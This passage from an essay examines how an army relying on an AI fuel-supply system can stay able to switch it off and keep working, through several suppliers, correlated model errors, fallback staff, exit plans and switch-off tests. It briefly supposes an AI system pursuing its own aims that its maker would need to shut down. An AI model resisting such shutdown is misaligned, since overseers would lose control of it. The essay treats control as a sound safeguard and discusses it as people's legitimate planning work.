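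A remedy for one version can make another worse. If the army gives the commander sole power to override the system, he can correct a fault or resist the maker more quickly, but he also faces fewer obstacles to a coup. If the maker keeps a remote switch, it can shut down a system that pursues its own aims, but it can also disable an army that depends on the system. Requiring two officers from different branches to approve any change to the system's instructions would obstruct a disloyal commander or a bribed technician. It would also delay the repair of a broken sensor while the brigades ran short of fuel.

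## Ways to keep control while relying on AI

An army that relies on an AI system to get fuel to its brigades needs another way to do that work if someone switches the system off. It can buy a second system, keep people who can do the work without one, prepare to change AI suppliers, or give the system less to do. Requiring two officers to approve every change to the system may stop a disloyal commander, but it does not keep fuel moving during a shutdown.

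### Several suppliers

After ordering Claude's removal, the Pentagon cleared eight other AI companies for its classified networks. In its announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the War Department promised to build an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock", so that it could leave any supplier without much difficulty. On 31 August it also added Grok and ChatGPT to its unclassified platform, GenAI.mil, which already had Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

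Smaller companies benefited too. EdgeRunner AI told Military Times that the military had offered it clearance to handle secret data within three months. This normally takes 18 months or longer. If three months becomes normal, the Pentagon could replace a supplier much faster. But the approval process is meant to find security flaws, and a shorter one may miss some.

The eight suppliers do different jobs, so they cannot all replace one another. Federal News Network's *The Pentagon is rewriting how it buys AI* (2026) says that OpenAI and Google supply frontier models, Nvidia supplies computing hardware, SpaceX supplies connections, and Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon deploy the result. If OpenAI withdrew, Nvidia could not take over its work. By this account, only two of the eight are there mainly for their frontier models, although SpaceX also has Grok.

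The choice of models may also narrow again. Vincent quotes Emil Michael saying that the industry's leader changes every month. If every office moves to whichever model is best at the time, most of the work will again depend on one company, though a different one each time. Toh and Mullins point out that the Pentagon has relied on competition before. It outsourced more and more of its technology from the late 1970s, and when defence budgets fell after the Cold War, the industry consolidated into a few dominant firms.

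Using several suppliers also makes integration and coordination harder, as Federal News Network acknowledges. A command with 50 automated workflows and three models has 150 combinations to test, and must retest 50 of them whenever one company updates its model. Busy staff will be tempted to test only the model they use. They would then have contracts with two other companies without knowing whether their workflows would run on those companies' models.

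### Why different systems make the same mistakes

A second system can also check the first. Suppose each system gets 1 per cent of convoy plans wrong. If their errors are independent, both get the same plan wrong 0.01 per cent of the time (0.01 × 0.01). If the second system errs in half of the cases where the first does, both are wrong 0.5 per cent of the time (0.01 × 0.5), or fifty times as often. When several systems fail on the same cases because they share data, design or suppliers, this is called *correlated failure*.

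Engineers have long tried to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions at once and accepting the majority answer. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

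Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99 per cent of the time. But more than one program failed on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The students had worked separately but made some of the same mistakes. Four, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds its figures. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people get the same parts wrong. They cautioned that they had tested only one small program and that their result did not make the method useless.

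AI coding agents have the same weakness. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to agents running 23 different models, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. More than one program failed on 429 of the million further tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Using agents from different companies did not prevent this. Of 158 pairs of faulty programs written by different agent systems, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs made the same geometry error, using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

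Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one program failed 10,469 times, which accounts for more than half of the 387. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. Voting therefore protected well against one bad program, but much less well against an error that many programs shared.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, also found that using different models helps only up to a point. They tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88 to 91 per cent, less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When one model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30 per cent of that potential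 improvement.

An officer who compares two systems' answers will notice an error if the answers differ, but not if both systems give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens. In one set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they picked at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had made them. Some of these wrong answers may be tempting ones that would also mislead people.

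Suppose each of the supply command's two systems gets eight of the day's 800 plans wrong. Both are wrong on the same four plans, and they give the same wrong answer in about 60 per cent of those cases. By comparing the two systems' answers, officers would miss only two or three bad plans a day (4 × 0.6), and would have about ten disagreements to investigate. If the systems' errors were independent, and they gave the same wrong answer in only a third of the cases where both were wrong, officers would miss about one bad plan every five weeks.

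Comparing the answers of two AI systems works less well when a problem has several good answers. Two reliable systems may send a convoy by different roads, so officers would investigate many disagreements in which neither system was wrong. The comparison fails if both systems read the same false stock record. A second source of data, such as a weekly count by someone at the depot, may therefore be a better check than a second model.

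### When everyone uses the same algorithm

Relying on one system can make decisions worse even when the system doesn't fail. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for two firms that hire from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can use its own recruiters or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

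An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Only one of three candidates is any good. Each firm's recruiters rank the good candidate first 60 per cent of the time, second 20 per cent and third 20 per cent. The algorithm ranks her first 65 per cent of the time, second 20 per cent and third 15 per cent.

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two candidates, so one of them gets the best candidate 85 per cent of the time (0.65 + 0.20). If both use their own recruiters, the firm that chooses first gets her 60 per cent of the time. When it misses her, the other firm's recruiters make their own assessment and get her 70 per cent of the time, so one of the two firms hires her 88 per cent of the time (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.70). Yet each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and both end up worse off.

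An army could face this problem if its units competed for the same local drivers or repair yards and all consulted one AI system. The army could avoid much of the problem by having one headquarters assign the drivers.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a shared system can combine the rankings of many algorithms, and reports that this did best in its simulations, slightly ahead of separate algorithms. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives an upper limit on how much a hiring market can lose from shared advice, and concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave. Both results are good reasons not to worry much about accuracy, but they do little to reduce dependence, because everyone who uses the combined system still has to stop work when it stops.

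### People who can still do the work

American forces already plan for losing their communications. A PACE plan lists four ways of passing messages in the order to try them: primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. A unit might start with a data link, then try a satellite phone, then a long-range radio, and finally send a courier. Everyone learns the order beforehand because they cannot discuss it once they lose contact.

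The supply command could make a similar plan. Its primary method would be the AI system. The alternate would be an older planning program that loads a copy of the stock figures every night, and the contingency would be spreadsheets and telephones. In an emergency, each depot would send a fixed load of fuel to a named brigade every day until told otherwise. Some fuel would go to the wrong place, but no brigade would run out, and the depots would need neither a planner nor a working telephone.

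Such a plan can fail if any of its four methods depend on the same thing. If the data link and the satellite phone use the same satellite, losing it disables both, and the old program and the spreadsheets both need the nightly stock figures. PACE plans are also meant for losses that everyone notices. If a system keeps sending orders but some of them are wrong, there is no obvious moment to change methods. The command would have to agree in advance when to switch to the alternate method, for example whenever a hand count at any depot differs from the system's figure by more than a tenth.

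In the mid-2000s, the US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars, which satellite navigation seemed to have made obsolete. The Academy resumed the lessons in 2015, largely because an enemy might jam or hack the satellites. A sailor using this method measures a star's height above the horizon with a sextant, then works out the ship's position from that height, the exact time and a printed almanac.

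A sextant is a good fallback because it fails for different reasons from a satellite receiver. Clouds make it useless, but an enemy cannot jam it, and it is cheap to keep. However, it gives a position only to within a mile or two, and far too slowly to guide a missile, so it replaces only one of a warship's many uses for satellite navigation. Learning to use it well also takes more than a few hours in a classroom.

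The command would need people as well as methods. It could keep its former clerks on a reserve list and call them up for two weeks a year. This would keep their skills up cheaply, because twenty-five of them would together work about as many weeks as one full-time clerk. But in a war, other units might want the same people.

The command also has to practise working without the system. If a day without it cuts output to 40 per cent of normal, four one-day drills a year would reduce the year's output by 2.4 days' worth, or about two-thirds of 1 per cent. One drill a year is probably too few, because pilots in the 1971 experiment had forgotten some procedures after four months.

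There is little direct evidence that shutdown drills work. Real shutdowns are rare, and organisations that practise for them may be better run in other ways too, so it is hard to tell whether the drills made the difference. But safety arrangements can fail when people need them, as OpenAI's automatic shutdown did in September 2026. A realistic drill might have exposed the fault beforehand.

Passing a drill is weak evidence if failures are rare. The least reliable program in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed about 1 per cent of the time, so it had roughly a one in seven chance of passing 200 random tests. Similarly, a command that copes for one quiet afternoon may still fail when a bridge is down and two brigades need fuel at once.

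### Plans for leaving a supplier

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and most other financial firms to have a documented plan for leaving the supplier of any digital service they buy for a critical or important function. They must test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically. The plan must identify alternatives and explain how the firm would move its data and work to another supplier or back in-house. The contract must also require the supplier to continue the service for an adequate transition period.

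The act deals with concentration too. Before signing such a contract, a firm must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace, and whether it already depends on the same supplier, or a closely connected one, for other things. It must then weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives. The act does not ban concentration or limit how much work one supplier may do, so a bank can decide that relying on one company is worth the risk.

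These rules help a firm whose supplier raises its prices, goes bankrupt in an orderly way or ends the relationship with notice. They help less when the firm must stop using a faulty system immediately, because a transition period only gives it several more months of the same service. Exit plans can also fail together. If ten banks plan to move to the same rival and it has room for two, each plan is sound on its own, but eight banks will have nowhere to go if they all leave at once.

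American civilian agencies have weaker rules. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memo M-25-22, which tells agencies to protect themselves against lock-in when they buy AI. Their contracts should let them take their data and models elsewhere, require suppliers to pass on the knowledge needed to run the system, and make prices clear. These terms remove some of the obstacles to switching suppliers, but an agency could have them all without ever having tried to switch.

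The memo also excludes AI that is part of a national security system. By law, that category includes systems for the command and control of military forces, so the memo probably doesn't cover Maven's use in operations. The Pentagon has promised in a press release to prevent lock-in, but the release sets no deadline and describes no test.

A test would show whether an organisation can use the data it owns on another system. Toh and Mullins link to a report about a custom US Navy cloud that could not be moved off Microsoft's Azure without being rebuilt. They want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop and maintain key parts of its AI, starting with its data systems, while still buying commercial technology. This would give it an alternative when a contract ended. But it would have to hire experts whom AI companies also want, and pay them for years before it saw much benefit.

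### Giving one system less to do

An organisation can also limit its dependence from the start by dividing functions among several systems. Suppose the supply command uses separate systems to keep stock records, plan convoys and send orders. If each works 99 per cent of the time and they fail independently, at least one will be down about 3 per cent of the time. A single equally reliable system doing all three jobs would be down 1 per cent of the time, but each outage would stop all three. Splitting the work therefore causes more outages, but nearly all of them leave two functions running, and all three would be down together for only about one hour in a million.

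This helps only if the functions can run without one another for a while. Planners could use yesterday's stock list for a day or two, but not for a month. The command would also give up some of the savings for which it bought a single hub. In return, officers could check the planning system's plans against stock records that the system could not alter.

Limits on an AI system's discretion keep particular decisions with people even while the system is running. A commander can state some of his intent in advance, but he can also place a limit outside the software. For example, he could let a depot's officers refuse any order that would take its reserve below two days' fuel. The limit would hold even if the system misinterpreted its instructions. But the officers might block a justified order in an emergency because they lacked information that the system had.

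Pentagon Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomous weapons, does not cover software that only recommends targets or plans. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose extending it to such software. They also propose that the military name one person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement that uses the software, and that people carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the process.

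The time needed for careful review depends on the number of targets. At the rate claimed for the Iran war, about 340 a day, spending ten minutes on each target at each of three stages would take 170 hours a day, or about 21 officers working eight-hour shifts. That is as many people as the whole targeting cell in the Scarlet Dragon exercises. A large military could supply that many officers, but it would be harder to find 21 who could still judge a target without the system's help. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn about losing this skill, but they recommend training people in how the systems fail rather than in working without them. An accountable officer who cannot work without the system would be blamed for its decisions but have little control over them.

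### A switch-off test

An organisation can adopt all these remedies on paper and still find the system just as hard to stop. It could test whether they work by switching the system off and recording how much of its essential work it still does after an hour, a day and a month. It would have to define essential work beforehand by its results. A supply command, for example, should count the fuel that reaches the brigades that need it, not the convoy orders its staff write.

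Here are invented results for two supply commands. One has kept its clerks and nightly stock figures, while the other has kept neither.

| Time since switch-off | Essential work done with a fallback | Essential work done without one |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 95% | 95% |
| One day | 80% | 40% |
| One month | 100% | 30% |

An hour after losing the AI system, a command with a fallback and one without look the same, because convoys already on the road are still following the system's last orders. (In an air-defence unit, the first hour might matter most.) By the next day, the command without a fallback doesn't know what its depots hold. After a month, the command with a fallback has fully recovered, while the other's output is still falling as its last stock list goes out of date.

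These figures can also be used to work out how likely a fault must be before each commander should stop the system. If output changes steadily between the first day and the end of the fourth week, the command with a fallback averages 90 per cent and loses 0.4 weeks' output. The command without one averages 35 per cent and loses 2.6 weeks' output. If its output then stays at 30 per cent for another 16 weeks, it loses a further 11.2 weeks' output, or 13.8 in all. If a fault would destroy 20 weeks' output, as before, the commander with a fallback should stop the system when he thinks a fault is more than 2 per cent likely (0.4/20). For the commander without one, the threshold is 69 per cent (13.8/20).

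An army can test how well it would manage without its AI supply system by switching the whole system off for a day in peacetime. No army would do this for a month, but it could run a test that long with a single brigade. The brigade's results would overstate how well the whole army would cope, because neighbouring units would still have the system and could help. Staff would also do too well if they knew the date and printed everything the night before, or if they could still look things up in the system. An outside inspector should therefore choose the day and block all access. If a commander thinks even one day is too dangerous in peacetime, that is already strong evidence that the army depends too much on the system.

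Repeating the test would reveal a decline that is otherwise easy to miss. If the share of work done after a day fell from 80 to 60 per cent in a year, the fallback would be getting worse, even if the system had worked perfectly throughout. The army could set a minimum, such as 70 per cent after a day, and give the system no new functions until the command met it again. Commanders would have a reason to make the test easier, which is another argument for an outside inspector.

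### Can an army afford spare capacity?

Clerks kept in reserve for an emergency could be driving lorries, and a firm that pays for two suppliers has higher costs than a rival that pays for one. If keeping spare capacity makes armies lose wars and firms lose markets, they will not survive long enough to benefit from it.

Suppose an army without a fallback delivers 100 units of supplies a day while its system works, but only 30 when it fails. An army with a fallback delivers 95 units while the system works and 80 when it fails. The fallback adds 50 units on each day of failure and loses five on every other day, so it delivers more overall only if the system is down more than about 9 per cent of the time, or 33 days a year. Most systems are far more reliable than that, so the objection to fallbacks is correct if the measure is average output.

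But an army can lose a war in a few bad days. If holding the front takes 50 units a day, the army without a fallback cannot hold it while the system is down, however much it delivered the month before. An enemy who knows this will try to disable the system on the day he attacks, so its past reliability is a poor guide to the danger. A fallback that delivers 50 units would be enough to hold the front, and would cost less than one that delivers 80. Armies already reason this way when they hold troops in reserve who could be fighting.

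The objection to keeping a fallback is stronger in a short war, which may end before the system fails, and in a market with thin profits. A firm that earns 3 per cent on its sales and spends 2 per cent of them on a fallback may go out of business before the outage it prepared for. Regulation can help firms by making every competitor pay for a fallback, as the EU's rules do for financial firms, but it cannot make an enemy keep staff who can do the work without AI.

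The objection mostly does not apply to measures that barely reduce daily output. For example, the supply command could save its stock figures every night and give each depot a standing order for emergencies.
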